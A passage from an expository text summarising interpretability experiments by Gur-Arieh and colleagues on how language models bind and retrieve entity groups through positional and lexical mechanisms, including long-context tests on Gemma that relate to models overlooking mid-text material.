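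These interventions come closer than the recall tests to meeting the requirement that contents act separately. Changing one vector makes a different group determine the answer, while the list of groups stays the same. But the separation is incomplete. When the copied position indicated a group in the middle of the list, many answers came from neighboring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could predict the model's choices well only by combining a broad peak around that position with a sharp peak for each of the other mechanisms. This combination scored 0.95 on average, on a scale where 1 means the predicted probabilities are identical to the model's. Position alone scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely.

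These experiments tested how retrieval selects an item rather than how many groups a model can hold. The main ones used 20 groups. Others varied the number and showed that the positional mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of the list as the list grows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested the Gemma model on longer texts by inserting sentences without relevant entities between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical mechanism became weaker. Apart from the first group, information about position almost vanished for the first half of the list but remained stronger for the second half. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often overlook material in the middle of a long text. In this test, each sentence of padding added entries but no groups.
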